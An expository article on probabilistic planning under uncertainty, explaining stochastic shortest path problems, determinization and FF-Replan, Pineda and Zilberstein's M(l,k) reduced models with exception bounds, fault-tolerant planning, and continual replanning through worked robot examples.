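# Reduced planning models with bounded exceptions, and learning which outcomes to keep

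## Planning when actions can have several outcomes

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence that uses computers to work out which actions will achieve a goal. In its classical form, every action has one known effect, so a plan is a list of actions to carry out in order. Many real tasks do not fit that form because grippers drop things, wheels slip, and a rover on Mars may end a drive somewhere other than where its operators sent it. Planning under uncertainty therefore gives each action several possible outcomes, each with a probability. The computer has to work out what to do after every outcome, and the amount of computation this takes grows quickly.

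A planner can save time by using a reduced model, a version of the problem that leaves out some outcomes. Such planners often do surprisingly well, but how reliable they are depends on which outcomes are left out. In some work, a learning algorithm makes that choice. Rare, harmful outcomes are the main concern, because a rule that keeps the most likely outcomes will tend to drop them.

### Stochastic shortest path problems

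The usual formal model is the stochastic shortest path problem, or SSP. Pineda and Zilberstein (2019), in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, define it by six things:

- a finite set of states S, the situations that can arise;
- a finite set of actions A;
- a transition function T(s′|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a cost C(s,a) for each action, positive everywhere except at the goal;
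- a start state s₀;
- a set of goal states G, where the process stops and costs nothing more.

The outcomes of actions can't be known in advance, so a solution is a policy, which assigns an action to each state, rather than a fixed list of actions. This assumes that the agent can always observe which state it is in. Planners call a policy "proper" if it reaches the goal with probability 1, and the standard definition of an SSP requires that at least one proper policy exists. Even a proper policy may have no guaranteed limit on the number of steps it takes, because it can contain loops, such as picking up a block again whenever the gripper drops it.

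The value of a state under a policy is the total cost that the policy will incur from there to the goal, on average. The best achievable value V satisfies the Bellman equation, with V(s) = 0 at every goal and, everywhere else,

V(s) = minₐ [ C(s,a) + Σ T(s′|s,a) · V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all the states s′ that can follow. In words: for each action, add its own cost to the average value of the places it may lead to, then take the cheapest action.

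Suppose a delivery robot at a junction in an office building can take a ramp or go through the offices. Taking the ramp costs 1. With probability 0.9 the robot reaches the main hall, from which the rest of the trip costs 2. With probability 0.1 it slides into a side corridor, from which the rest of the trip costs 12. Going through the offices costs 2 and always leads to a door from which the rest of the trip costs 3.

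Ramp: 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 4.0

Offices: 2 + 1.0 × 3 = 5.0

The junction gets the value 4.0 and the policy sends the robot up the ramp. This calculation is one Bellman backup. Usually the values of the following states are also estimates, so the textbook algorithm, value iteration, starts from a guess, backs up every state, and repeats the sweep until the values hardly change. According to Bonet and Hansen's *Heuristic Search for Planning under Uncertainty*, this converges to the optimal values if a proper policy exists and every improper policy has infinite cost from some state. The second condition always holds if all actions have positive costs.

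### Why planners care about reachable states

Value iteration needs a number for every state, so it becomes impractical when there are too many states. Planning languages describe a state by a set of variables, such as whether the door is open or whether the robot holds the parcel. With n true-or-false variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, so thirty variables give more than a billion states. A problem description of a page or two can therefore define more states than any computer could list, let alone sweep repeatedly.

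Most of those states may have nothing to do with the task. Heuristic search therefore starts at s₀ and examines only states that a promising policy could reach. It needs an admissible heuristic, which is an estimate of the remaining cost that never exceeds the true cost. The search can skip any state whose estimated cost is already too high, because the true cost is at least as high.

Work on reduced models often uses two such algorithms, LAO* and LRTDP. LAO* keeps a graph of the states that the current best policy can reach. In each round it follows that policy from the start, adds the successors of any state at the edge of the graph, and backs up values on the way back. If the new values make another action look better, the policy and the graph change. The algorithm stops once the best policy leads to no unexamined state and the values have settled. LRTDP, which Bonet and Geffner introduced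 in *Labeled RTDP*, simulates runs from the start state. In each run it repeatedly takes the action that currently looks best, backs up the value of the state it is leaving, and draws the outcome at random according to the probabilities. It then goes back over the visited states, last one first, and labels a state "solved" when its value and the values of all states reachable from it under the current policy have settled. Later runs can stop at solved states, and the search ends when the start state is solved.

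Pineda and Zilberstein stress that the run time of both algorithms depends heavily on the number of reachable states, which can still be large. Bonet and Hansen caution that the states an optimal policy visits need not be a small fraction of the whole, and that the fraction is hard to estimate beforehand. Every outcome with a probability above zero opens a branch, however unlikely. Ten steps can unfold in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways if each action has three outcomes (though many of these may lead to the same states), compared with one way if each action has a single outcome. Reduced models are meant to save computation by limiting this branching.

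### Determinization and FF-Replan

The most drastic reduction is determinization, which leaves every action with exactly one outcome. The result is a classical planning problem, and classical planners are very fast. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes two ways to determinize a problem.

Most-likely-outcome determinization keeps each action's most probable outcome and deletes the others. On the robot's ramp, this removes the slide into the side corridor, so the ramp appears to cost 1 + 2 = 3.

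All-outcomes determinization keeps every outcome and turns each into a separate action with a certain effect. The ramp becomes two actions, "ramp to hall" with a total of 3 and "ramp to side corridor" with a total of 13. The classical planner can pick either, so it picks the first, which has the lower total. The slide is still in the model, but it doesn't affect the total the planner uses for the ramp. The model also drops the probabilities, so "ramp to hall" would still have a total of 3 if the chances were reversed, with 0.9 for the slide and 0.1 for the hall. One advantage of the method is that if some sequence of outcomes leads to the goal, the goal is also reachable in the determinized model. This is not guaranteed when only the most likely outcomes are kept.

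FF-Replan determinizes the problem once, passes it to a classical planner called FF, and executes the resulting plan. It does not prepare for unexpected outcomes in advance. When an action leads to a state that is not in the plan, it calls FF again from that state, and it repeats this until it reaches the goal.

In 2004 the International Planning Competition held its first track for probabilistic problems. Ten planners from seven groups took part, according to the organisers' report, Younes, Littman and colleagues (2005), in *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition*. Most entrants used methods built for Markov decision processes, the wider family to which SSPs belong. FF-Replan, with most-likely-outcome determinization, beat them all. Yoon and colleagues later ran the all-outcomes version on the same problems, under the same limit of thirty trials and fifteen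 minutes per problem. Some of their results, as the number of trials out of thirty that reached the goal:

| Domain | What can go wrong | Most likely outcome | All outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxworld (five problems) | A vehicle arrives in the wrong city | 30 on each | 30 on each |
| Air travel variant | The step that completes an action nearly always fails | 0 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi variant | Moving two disks at once may make the goal unreachable | 0 | 11 |
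| Exploding blocks | A block explodes and destroys the table or a block the goal needs | 3 | 5 |

Boxworld shows why replanning won. A vehicle that ends up in the wrong city can drive on from there, so a planner that ignores possible mishaps and replans when one occurs loses only a little time. Younes and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the disproportionate number of such problems, which were classical puzzles with some noise added, even though they had designed other domains specifically to defeat replanning.

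The other rows show two separate ways to fail. In the air travel problem, the step that completes the trip is unlikely to succeed, so the traveller has to repeat it until it works. Most-likely-outcome determinization removes the successful outcome from the model, which makes the goal unreachable, so FF finds no plan. Keeping all outcomes fixes this completely.

The all-outcomes model does not solve the exploding-blocks problem. Setting down a live block can destroy whatever is beneath it, so it is sensible to set blocks down on something the goal does not need until they have gone off, and only then build the tower. This precaution wastes moves in a model without explosions, and also in the all-outcomes model, because there the planner can always choose the version of the action in which nothing explodes. The other planners compared with FF-Replan all scored zero on this problem, even those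 that reasoned about probabilities. On the Tower of Hanoi variant, however, two of the others reached the goal 15 and 17 times.

### Dead ends and the cost cap

A dead end is a state from which no goal can be reached. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, say that unavoidable dead ends are common and that typical causes are limited resources and actions that may fail. An agent in a dead end keeps accumulating action costs forever, so its expected cost is infinite. The expected cost is also infinite from any state where the policy has any chance of leading to a dead end. This does no harm if a safe route exists, because the infinite cost drives the search away from the dangerous one. But if every route carries some risk, every policy has infinite expected cost, and the Bellman equation gives no basis for preferring a careful policy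 to a reckless one.

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, worked out how to handle dead ends. Charging a fixed penalty D on arrival in a dead end can give a state that can still reach the goal a higher expected cost than the dead end. Suppose a state's only action costs ε(D + 1), reaches the goal with probability ε and leads to a dead end with probability 1 − ε. The state's expected cost is then D + ε, compared with D for the dead end. Raising D does not help, because the difference is always ε.

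They therefore cap the value of every state at D:

V(s) = min { D, minₐ [ C(s,a) + Σ T(s′|s,a) · V(s′) ] }.

This amounts to adding a "give up" action to every state, which has cost D and ends the process. Since the agent can now always finish, the problem is an ordinary SSP again, and LAO* and LRTDP work on it with almost no change. Pineda and Zilberstein's first paper on the subject, *Planning Under Uncertainty Using Reduced Models* (2014), uses this approach with D = 500 in a problem where a flat tyre can strand a car.

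The choice of D determines how much a catastrophe weighs in the plan. If the robot in the ramp example falls down a staircase when it slips and stays there, the ramp has an expected cost of 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × D, or 2.8 + 0.1D, against 5 for the offices. At D = 20 the ramp's expected cost is 4.8, so the optimal policy takes it, with a one-in-ten chance of losing the robot. At D = 22 the two routes tie. At D = 500 the ramp's expected cost is 52.8, and every optimal policy avoids it. In general, a dead end that follows an action with probability p adds p × D to the expected cost of that action, so even with D = 500 a one-in-a-thousand disaster adds only 0.5.

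In a starker example from Kolobov and colleagues, one action costs 1 and ends at the goal or in a dead end with equal probability, while another costs 3 and always reaches the goal. With D = 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so minimizing expected cost doesn't favor the action that never fails. They also prove that every problem has a threshold for D above which the optimal policies are those with the lowest expected cost among the policies most likely to reach the goal. They know of no principled way to find a suitable D in advance, and recommend looking at the problem and guessing. In their tests on 21 benchmark problems, D = 500 was always high enough, and solving the capped problem was at least ten times faster than maximizing the goal probability directly.

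But the cap only affects outcomes that are in the model. Most-likely-outcome determinization deletes the fall from the robot's ramp, so the ramp costs 3 whether D is 20, 500 or a million. All-outcomes determinization also gives 3. Someone who sets D very high because they care a great deal about losing the robot gets the same plan as someone who does not care at all.

Replanning makes up for a missing outcome only if the goal can still be reached. A robot that slides into the side corridor loses some time but can compute a new route, while a robot at the foot of the stairs has no route to compute. A planner need not go as far as determinization. It can keep two or three outcomes of an action, or prepare for the omitted ones up to a fixed number of times, called the exception bound. Someone still has to choose which outcomes to keep, and probability is a poor guide because outcomes with very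 different consequences can be equally likely, as with the side corridor and the staircase, which both had a probability of 0.1.

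## Primary outcomes, exceptions and the exception bound

In 2014 Pineda and Zilberstein proposed a family of reduced models that lie between determinization and the full model. Two numbers determine how much uncertainty a model keeps. The first is how many outcomes of each action are always possible, and the second is how many times the other outcomes can occur along one path.

### The M(l,k) reduction

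An action in these models has a condition that must hold before the agent can use it, a cost, and a list of outcomes e₁, …, eₘ with probabilities p₁, …, pₘ. Outcome eᵢ takes the agent from state s to state τ(s, eᵢ). For each action a, a person or a learning algorithm picks a set Pₐ of primary outcomes. The action's other outcomes are exceptions.

The planner has to keep track of how many exceptions it still prepares for, so each state of the reduced model is a pair (s, j), where s is an ordinary state and j is the exception counter. With an exception bound of k, the counter runs from k down to 0. The start state is (s₀, k), and (s, j) is a goal whenever s is one. Actions and costs stay as they were. The transitions follow two rules:

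- **While j is above 0**, every outcome can happen, with its true probability pᵢ. A primary outcome leads to (τ(s, eᵢ), j) and an exception leads to (τ(s, eᵢ), j − 1).
- **When j is 0**, only primary outcomes can happen. Each leads to (τ(s, eᵢ), 0) with a new probability p′ᵢ, and every exception has probability 0.

The new probabilities have to be positive and add up to 1, and otherwise the definition leaves them open. Pineda and Zilberstein renormalize, which means dividing each primary outcome's probability by the total for all the primary outcomes of that action:

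p′ᵢ = pᵢ / (sum of the probabilities of the outcomes in Pₐ).

An M(l,k) reduction is any model of this kind in which no action has more than l primary outcomes. There are usually many ways to choose the primary outcomes, so l and k don't determine a single model. The bound k applies to the whole path, so a wheel slip in the corridor and a jammed door at the end of it count towards the same total.

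The 2014 paper counts exceptions up from (s₀, 0) until they reach k. The countdown comes from the 2019 journal paper, whose definition correctly gives the start state as (s₀, k). Its pseudocode still starts at (s₀, 0), an error left over from counting up. Starting a countdown there would leave the planner no exceptions to prepare for. Pineda's (2019) doctoral dissertation, *Efficient Probabilistic Reasoning Using Partial State-Space Exploration*, also counts down and has the same error.

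### A robot on a ledge

Suppose a robot has to cross a ledge. Each step costs 1 and has three possible outcomes. The robot moves ahead with probability 0.80, stalls and stays where it is with probability 0.15, or falls with probability 0.05. A fall is a dead end. With l = 1, moving ahead is the only primary outcome, and with l = 2 stalling is primary as well. If x is the robot's position and x+1 the next one, the transitions are:

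| Reduction | From | Moves ahead | Stalls | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l = 1, k = 0 | (x, 0) | 1.00 to (x+1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| l = 1, k = 1 | (x, 1) | 0.80 to (x+1, 1) | 0.15 to (x, 0) | 0.05 to (fallen, 0) |
| | (x, 0) | 1.00 to (x+1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| l = 2, k = 1 | (x, 1) | 0.80 to (x+1, 1) | 0.15 to (x, 1) | 0.05 to (fallen, 0) |
| | (x, 0) | 0.842 to (x+1, 0) | 0.158 to (x, 0) | 0 |

The figures in the last row are 0.80 / 0.95 and 0.15 / 0.95. Renormalizing moves 0.042 of the fall's 0.05 probability to moving ahead, so once the counter is at 0, a would-be fall mostly counts as a success in the model. Adding the whole 0.05 to the stall would also satisfy the definition, giving 0.80 and 0.20. In 2014 Pineda and Zilberstein mentioned that they were looking into redistributing the probability according to how similar the outcomes are, but the published experiments use plain renormalization.

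The two models with k = 1 differ in what a stall does. With l = 1 a stall uses up the only exception, and after that the model contains no falls. With l = 2 the robot can stall ten times and the fall is still there. Now suppose that the robot is one step from the goal and that the cost cap D, the most that any state can cost, is 500. The expected costs are:

l = 1, k = 0: V = 1

l = 1, k = 1: V = 1 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 500 = 26.15

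l = 2, k = 1: V = 1 + 0.15 × V + 0.05 × 500, so V = 26 / 0.85 ≈ 30.59

The full model also gives 30.59. The reduction with l = 2 loses nothing here because the only exception is a fall, which ends the trip. Its last row in the table matters only if the robot has used up its exception on another action before reaching the ledge.

When that happens, the plan can change for the worse. Suppose a safe detour costs 10. With one exception left, the plan under both models with k = 1 is to take the detour. With none left, the ledge appears to cost 1 (l = 1) or 1.19 (l = 2), so the plan is to cross it. If the robot's wheel slips in the corridor, the plan therefore switches to the more dangerous route at the ledge. Pineda and Zilberstein's agent computes a new plan when the counter reaches 0, but it carries out one more action from the old plan in the meantime, which could be the step onto the ledge.

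### Writing the reduction into the problem file

A reduced model is itself a stochastic shortest path problem, so solving it doesn't require a special planner. Pineda and Zilberstein describe a compiler that rewrites the problem in PPDDL, a standard language for probabilistic planning problems. The user first tags the primary outcomes. For the ledge robot with l = 2, the tagged action could look like this, where ?x and ?y stand for neighbouring positions:

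```
(:action step
 :parameters (?x ?y - position)
 :precondition (and (robot-at ?x) (next ?x ?y))
 :effect (probabilistic
    0.80 (and (primary) (robot-at ?y) (not (robot-at ?x)))
    0.15 (primary)
    0.05 (and (fallen) (not (robot-at ?x)))))
```

The tag is a fact called "primary" that is true from the start, so making it true again changes nothing and an ordinary planner can still read the file as the full problem. The compiler removes the tags and adds a fact called "exc". With k = 1, exc is false while the plan still prepares for an exception (j = 1) and true afterwards (j = 0). It then replaces the effect with two conditional ones:

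```
 :effect (and
    (when (not (exc))
      (probabilistic
        0.80 (and (robot-at ?y) (not (robot-at ?x)))
        0.15 (and)
        0.05 (and (fallen) (not (robot-at ?x)) (exc))))
    (when (exc)
      (probabilistic
        0.842 (and (robot-at ?y) (not (robot-at ?x)))
        0.158 (and))))
```

The first branch keeps all three outcomes and sets exc if the robot falls. The second keeps only the primary outcomes, with their renormalized probabilities. These branches correspond to the last two rows of the table above, and LAO*, LRTDP or any other solver that accepts PPDDL can use them directly. Pineda and Zilberstein give the details for k = 1 and note that the method extends to higher bounds.

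PPDDL lets an author leave out an outcome in which nothing changes, but the compiler treats an omitted outcome as an exception. The stall has its own line above because it would otherwise use up the allowed exception.

The other convention is that the compiler renormalizes nested probabilistic effects separately at each level. In an example from the 2014 paper, e₁ has probability 0.2, e₅ has 0.2, and a group with probability 0.6 contains e₂, e₃ and e₄ with shares of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45. When e₂ and e₅ are the exceptions, the compiler gives e₁, e₃ and e₄ overall probabilities of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45, whereas renormalizing all three together would give about 0.31, 0.28 and 0.42. The compiler's method redistributes the probability of e₂ only within its group, which Pineda and Zilberstein prefer because outcomes written together tend to have similar effects.

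Primary outcomes don't have to be likely or desirable. In their paper, Pineda and Zilberstein compile an action that moves a car, which gets a flat tyre with probability 0.4. They tag the flat tyre as primary, so arriving with the tyre intact is the exception. After one such arrival, the car gets a flat on every move in the reduced model.

### When the reduced model is smaller

A reduced model has k + 1 copies of every state, so it is nominally larger than the original. Solving it takes less computation because heuristic search can reach fewer states from the start. For example, ten steps with three outcomes each can unfold in 59,049 ways. With one primary outcome per action and k = 0, only one of these remains. With k = 1, 21 remain, because either nothing goes wrong or one of two exceptions happens at one of the ten steps. The number rises to 201 for k = 2 and 1,161 for k = 3.

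However, many of these histories can end in the same state, and then the saving may disappear. A ten-step ledge has only 12 states: eleven positions and the fallen state. The reduction with l = 1 and k = 0 reaches 11 of them. With l = 1 and k = 1, the planner can reach 23 pairs of state and counter, almost twice the number of states in the full model. This is because a stall leaves the robot in a position that the search already has to consider, but with a different counter. Making the stall primary brings the number back to 12.

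The reduction therefore helps most when exceptions lead to parts of the problem that the agent would not otherwise visit. It helps less, or does harm, when exceptions lead back to states the agent would visit anyway, because each increase in k can add another copy of them. Pineda and Zilberstein observed this on a simulated racetrack with 34,897 states. For one of its three goals, planning with k = 3, including all replanning, took 8.1 seconds with one primary outcome and 18.5 seconds with two, while the full model took 6.8 seconds. With k = 1, the same goal took less than half a second. They also note that value iteration gains nothing from a reduction with k above 0, because it has to process all the copies, reachable or not.

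### Where the two kinds of determinization fit

Most-likely-outcome determinization is a reduction with l = 1 and k = 0 in which each Pₐ contains the most probable outcome. Keeping a different single outcome also gives an M(1,0) reduction. *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* (2017) keeps one primary outcome but allows k to exceed 0. If l is large enough for every outcome to be primary, there are no exceptions, so the reduced model is the full model for any k.

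All-outcomes determinization also keeps every outcome, but it is not an M(l,k) reduction for any choice of l, k and primary outcomes. An M(l,k) reduction has the same actions as the original problem, and after the planner chooses an action, each outcome the model allows can occur with its probability. All-outcomes determinization lets the planner choose the outcome too, so in the ledge example the planner would never choose to fall.

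The all-outcomes model can lead to a very bad plan on the racetrack. A car there can speed up or slow down in each of two directions, or keep its speed. Keeping its speed has a small chance of nudging the car in any direction. A planner using this model can pick whichever nudge it needs at each step, so it may produce a plan that never chooses to speed up and relies on a series of unlikely nudges.

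### Fault-tolerant planning

Planning for a limited number of exceptions is older than the M(l,k) reduction, and it began without probabilities. In *Synthesis of Fault Tolerant Plans for Non-Deterministic Domains* (2003), Jensen, Veloso and Bryant introduced plans that can recover from up to n errors, an approach they developed further in *Fault Tolerant Planning* (2004). They reasoned that most actions have one normal effect and fail only occasionally, but hardly any action is certain to succeed. They therefore give each action one primary effect and a set of secondary effects for its possible failures, and add a fault counter to the state. An n-fault tolerant plan must reach the goal in every execution with at most n faults, and the best such plan has the shortest worst case. Their example is a twin-engine aircraft, which can survive the loss of one engine but perhaps not of both.

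This requirement is strict because a single unrecoverable fault rules out any plan that might run into it, however improbable the fault is. In a model of NASA's Deep Space One spacecraft, Jensen and colleagues could include only two of the four original faults, even with n = 1, because the electrical system lacked redundancy.

*Fault Tolerant Planning* (Domshlak, 2013) generalized the model by allowing several primary effects per action and letting some failures count as more than one fault. In one example, a robot has to drive over roads where it may get a flat tyre, and there are spare tyres at two places along the way. In a plan for no faults, the robot ignores the spares. In a plan for one fault, it picks up one spare, and in a plan for two, it makes a detour to collect both before it starts on the unsafe roads.

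Domshlak's paper mostly studies how hard such plans are to find. With one primary effect per action, deciding whether a plan exists is in PSPACE, so in the worst case it is no harder than classical planning. An algorithm can follow the fault-free path, check at each step that the agent could recover from every possible fault, and return to the path, remembering only about one state per fault. With two primary effects, the path can branch at every step without using up a fault, and the problem becomes EXPTIME-hard, as hard as planning for every outcome. The result concerns guaranteed success, not expected cost, but it suggests that going from l = 1 to l = 2 is a bigger change than adding one to k. Pineda and Zilberstein use the same structure. With l = 1, the part of a reduced model where j = 0 is a classical planning problem, and they built a version of LAO* that passes it to FF.

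Domshlak also translated the one-primary-effect problems into classical planning and tested the translation on thirty grids with unsafe roads. A conventional planner proved that 29 of the grids had no plan that could reach the goal under every possible outcome. For many of the grids, the translation still produced plans that could tolerate one, two or four faults.

Pineda, Lu and colleagues added probabilities in *Fault-Tolerant Planning under Uncertainty* (2013). They used error models that give the probability of each fault, and looked for the plan that performs best for a bounded number of faults. They found that adding possible errors to a problem greatly increased the number of reachable states and slowed LAO*, so they set a bound. Faults can also be human. In Robohub's *Programming safety into self driving cars*, Zilberstein gives the example of a driver who does not take the wheel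 when asked to, in a car moving at sixty miles an hour. A year after the 2013 paper, the M(l,k) reduction applied the same kind of bound to outcomes in general, not only faults.

Requiring a plan to survive any k faults can lead to the opposite decision from weighing k exceptions by their probability. If the ledge robot has to survive one fault, it must take the detour, even if the detour costs 1,000. If there is no detour, there is no valid plan. A planner that uses the reduction with l = 2 and k = 1 compares costs instead. One step from the goal, with D = 500, it sends the robot over the ledge if the detour costs more than 30.59. If falls were a thousand times rarer, that threshold would drop to about 1.2, but the fault-tolerant plan would stay the same.

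An M(l,k) plan does not guarantee that the agent will survive even one exception. The planner may accept a known risk of a fatal exception if its probability is low enough and D is not too high. A fault-tolerant plan guarantees survival up to its bound, but it treats common and rare faults alike. Jensen and colleagues left adjusting for likelihood to future work.

The two approaches also treat the counter differently. Domshlak proves that if every action has a primary effect and some plan tolerates the required number of faults, then some such plan always takes the same action in a given state, regardless of how many faults have already happened. This is because an action that works when several more faults are possible also works when fewer are. The ledge robot's plan does depend on the count, since it takes the detour when one exception remains and the ledge when none do.

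Domshlak's definition and stochastic shortest path problems also treat retrying differently. Suppose the ledge had only stalls and no falls, and the planner treated stalling as primary. Domshlak's definition requires every execution within the bound to finish, so the crossing would fail it, because the robot could stall forever without a fault. In a stochastic shortest path problem, endless stalling has probability 0, and the stalls only raise the expected cost of a step from 1 to about 1.19.

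*Action-Failure Resilient Planning* (Aineto, Gaudenzi and colleagues, 2023) presents a more recent version, which starts from a classical problem in which any action may fail. A failed action leaves the state unchanged, and the agent may not try it again. A K-resilient plan guarantees that after up to K failures the agent can still reach the goal by some other sequence of actions. This model fits a blocked road or a closed petrol station. It would also cover the ledge robot's stall, but not its fall, because the fall changes the state. After more than K failures, the agent can still try to repair its plan, but the guarantee no longer holds.

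## Replanning during execution

The exception bound limits what the planner anticipates, but it has no effect on how many exceptions happen. Suppose a trip takes 50 steps and each step has a 0.1 chance of an exception. The probability of at most one exception is

0.9⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁹ ≈ 0.005 + 0.029 ≈ 0.034,

so a plan with k = 1 lasts the whole trip only about 3.4% of the time. The average trip has five exceptions. To cover 95% of trips, k would have to be 9, and the reduced model would then have ten copies of every state.

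Pineda and Zilberstein instead keep k small and have the agent compute a new plan while it carries out the old one. In 2013, Pineda and colleagues had already combined a bound on faults with this kind of replanning and reported near-optimal results even when the number of faults exceeded the bound.

### The continual replanning algorithm

The agent proceeds as follows:

1. Build the reduced model with start state (s₀, k) and solve it optimally, for example with LAO*.
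2. While the counter is above 0, carry out the plan's action for the current pair (s, j), lowering the counter after each exception.
3. When the counter is at 0, look up the plan's action a for (s, 0). Before starting it, create a dummy start state ŝ with a single action that costs nothing and leads to each pair (s′, k) with probability T(s′|s,a).
4. Carry out a and, at the same time, solve the reduced model from ŝ.
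5. When a finishes, switch to the new plan, set the counter to k, and go back to step 2.

The planner needs the dummy state because it has to start work before the outcome of action a is known. The dummy state's transitions use the full model's probabilities, so the new plan also covers outcomes that the old plan ruled out. If the ledge robot takes a step with its counter at 0, the old plan allows only for success, but the dummy state can lead to the next position, the same position or the fallen state. The dummy state's action has zero cost because the agent incurs the cost of a in any case.

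The 2019 pseudocode mistakenly starts at (s₀, 0), so an agent that followed it would go straight to step 3 and take its first action without allowing for exceptions. Step 5 would then set the counter to k, so the error would affect only the first action, though that action may be the dangerous one.

A plan with k = 0 contains no action for states that only an exception can lead to, so an agent that ends up in one has to wait for a new plan. A racing car can't wait, so in their 2014 experiments Pineda and Zilberstein had the planner quickly work out how to stop the car, and they added the cost of stopping to the total. With k = 1, the plan still has an action after the first exception, and the agent can carry it out while it computes the next plan. If that action produces a second exception, the new plan covers it.

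An agent with k = 0 could also avoid waiting if, during each action, it planned for all of that action's possible outcomes. The algorithm as written does this, because the counter is always at 0 when k = 0, but the 2014 experiments didn't use it that way.

### The exact cost of replanning

Systems that mix planning with execution often rely on rules of thumb about when to plan, so researchers have to measure their performance in simulations. The rule here is simple enough that researchers can calculate the average cost exactly.

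Let πₖ be an optimal plan for the reduced model that covers every pair (s, j), including those the agent will never reach. The agent doesn't compute all of πₖ, but every action it takes agrees with it (if the planner always breaks ties in the same way), because the best action at (s, j) doesn't depend on where planning started. The agent's progress is therefore a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. From (s, j), with a = πₖ(s, j), the chain moves as follows:

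- **If j is above 0**, the transitions are those of the reduced model.
- **If j is 0**, every outcome, primary or not, leads to (s′, k) with probability T(s′|s,a).

The second rule replaces the reduced model's renormalized probabilities with the real ones, and the move from 0 to k is the switch to the new plan. The expected cost from each pair, which Pineda and Zilberstein call V_cp for "continual planning", satisfies

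V_cp(s, j) = C(s,a) + Σ Pr(s′, j′ | s, j) · V_cp(s′, j′),

with V_cp = 0 at the goals. This is the Bellman equation without the minimum, since πₖ has already fixed the action. Their Proposition 1 is that V_cp(s₀, k) is the expected cost of continual replanning in the original problem.

As an example, suppose the ledge robot starts in a corridor. Driving to the ledge costs 1. With probability 0.1, a wheel slips on the way, which counts as an exception, but the robot still arrives. At the ledge, it is one step from the goal. It can cross at a cost of 1, with the same probabilities as before (0.80 to reach the goal, 0.15 to stall, 0.05 to fall), or take the safe detour at a cost of 10. The cap D is 500, and only success is primary.

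With k = 1, the plan is again to take the detour at (ledge, 1) and to cross at (ledge, 0). The real costs are:

V_cp(ledge, 1) = 10

V_cp(ledge, 0) = 1 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 500 = 27.5

V_cp(corridor, 1) = 1 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 27.5 = 12.75

In the second line, a stall costs another 10 because the new plan is ready by then and sends the robot on the detour. The same calculation for other bounds gives:

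| k | Cost in the reduced model | Real average cost with replanning | Chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 31.59 | 5.9% |
| 1 | 10.10 | 12.75 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 11.00 | 11.00 | 0 |

The lowest possible cost in the full model is 11. With k = 0, the robot always crosses and tries again whenever it stalls. With k = 1, it does worse than the optimum only on the one trip in ten when a wheel slips and uses up the exception. With k = 2, it still has an exception left when it reaches the crossing, even after a slip.

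An exact value is especially useful when the harmful outcome is rare. With k = 1, the robot falls on one trip in 200. A simulation of 200 trips has a 37% chance of including no falls (0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), in which case the average cost would be about 10.3, below the true optimum.

The calculation requires a plan that covers every pair of state and counter. For k above 0, computing such a plan takes more work than solving the original problem by value iteration. Pineda and Zilberstein therefore use the calculation to judge a reduction in hindsight, and the agent can act without it.

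Proposition 1 also assumes that each new plan is ready by the time the current action ends. If planning takes longer, the agent has to wait, and V_cp does not account for the delay.

V_cp is an average cost, so a robot that spends exactly 12.75 on every trip gets the same score as the one that falls once in 200 trips. The proposition covers only cost, but we can also use the chain to compute the probability of a fall by setting all action costs to 0 and the value of the fallen state to 1.

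### Planning during every action

The robot with k = 1 gets into trouble because it starts to replan only when its plan no longer allows for exceptions. Pineda and Zilberstein suggest that an agent could replan after the first exception, even when k is greater than 1, or prepare for the most likely exceptions before any occur. A more thorough remedy is to keep planning throughout execution.

Pineda and Zilberstein (2014), in *Realtime Concurrent Planning and Plan Execution in Stochastic Domains*, studied this idea with the full model. They show that the obvious method, which keeps improving a plan from the original start state while the agent acts on the latest version, can fail to reach the goal. An early version may send the agent to a state that later versions avoid. The planner then stops improving the plan for that state, even though the agent is in it.

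Their algorithm, PLAN-EX, plans from the possible results of the action in progress, using the same kind of dummy state as above. They prove that it reaches the goal if the problem has no dead ends and the initial cost estimates are never too high. If the agent never reached the goal, it would keep returning to some finite set of states. The planner would keep updating the values of those states until they were correct, and the agent would then head for the goal. This argument fails if there are dead ends, because the agent may enter one while its cost estimate is still too low, and correcting the estimate afterwards can't get the agent to the goal.

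They tested PLAN-EX on a sailing problem with 20,000 states, and counted the time spent on planning alone as part of the cost:

| Method | Planning | Sailing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAO*, full plan before departure | 116.8 | 91.3 | 208.0 |
| Most-likely-outcome determinization with replanning | 3.6 | 241.0 | 244.6 |
| PLAN-EX with LAO* | 1.0 | 109.0 | 110.0 |
| Weighted LAO*, full plan before departure | 3.8 | 92.5 | 96.3 |

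Planning during execution nearly halved the total for LAO*. But weighted LAO*, which gives up some plan quality for speed, had the lowest total of all the methods, and it did all its planning in advance. The authors had to find its weight by trial and error, and a poor choice made it as slow as ordinary LAO* or slower. On a route-finding problem in which bad weather can block roads, both versions of LAO* ran out of memory when planning everything in advance, whereas PLAN-EX with ordinary LAO* reached the goal in 18 of 20 runs.

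In the 2019 paper, Pineda and Zilberstein apply the same idea to reduced models. They call this version of their algorithm anytime, meaning that the planner can be interrupted at any moment and still return an action. The agent first plans from (s₀, k) for a fixed time. It then takes the action with the best current estimate at (s, k). While that action runs, the agent plans for all the possible results, each with the counter at k. When the action ends, the agent stops planning and chooses again.

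The counter therefore never runs down during execution. In the corridor example with k = 1, the robot arrives at (ledge, 1) whether or not a wheel has slipped. If the planner has had enough time, the robot takes the detour, for an optimal average cost of 11. Otherwise, it acts on estimates that have not converged. Proposition 1 no longer gives the cost, because the robot's actions depend on how far the planner got.

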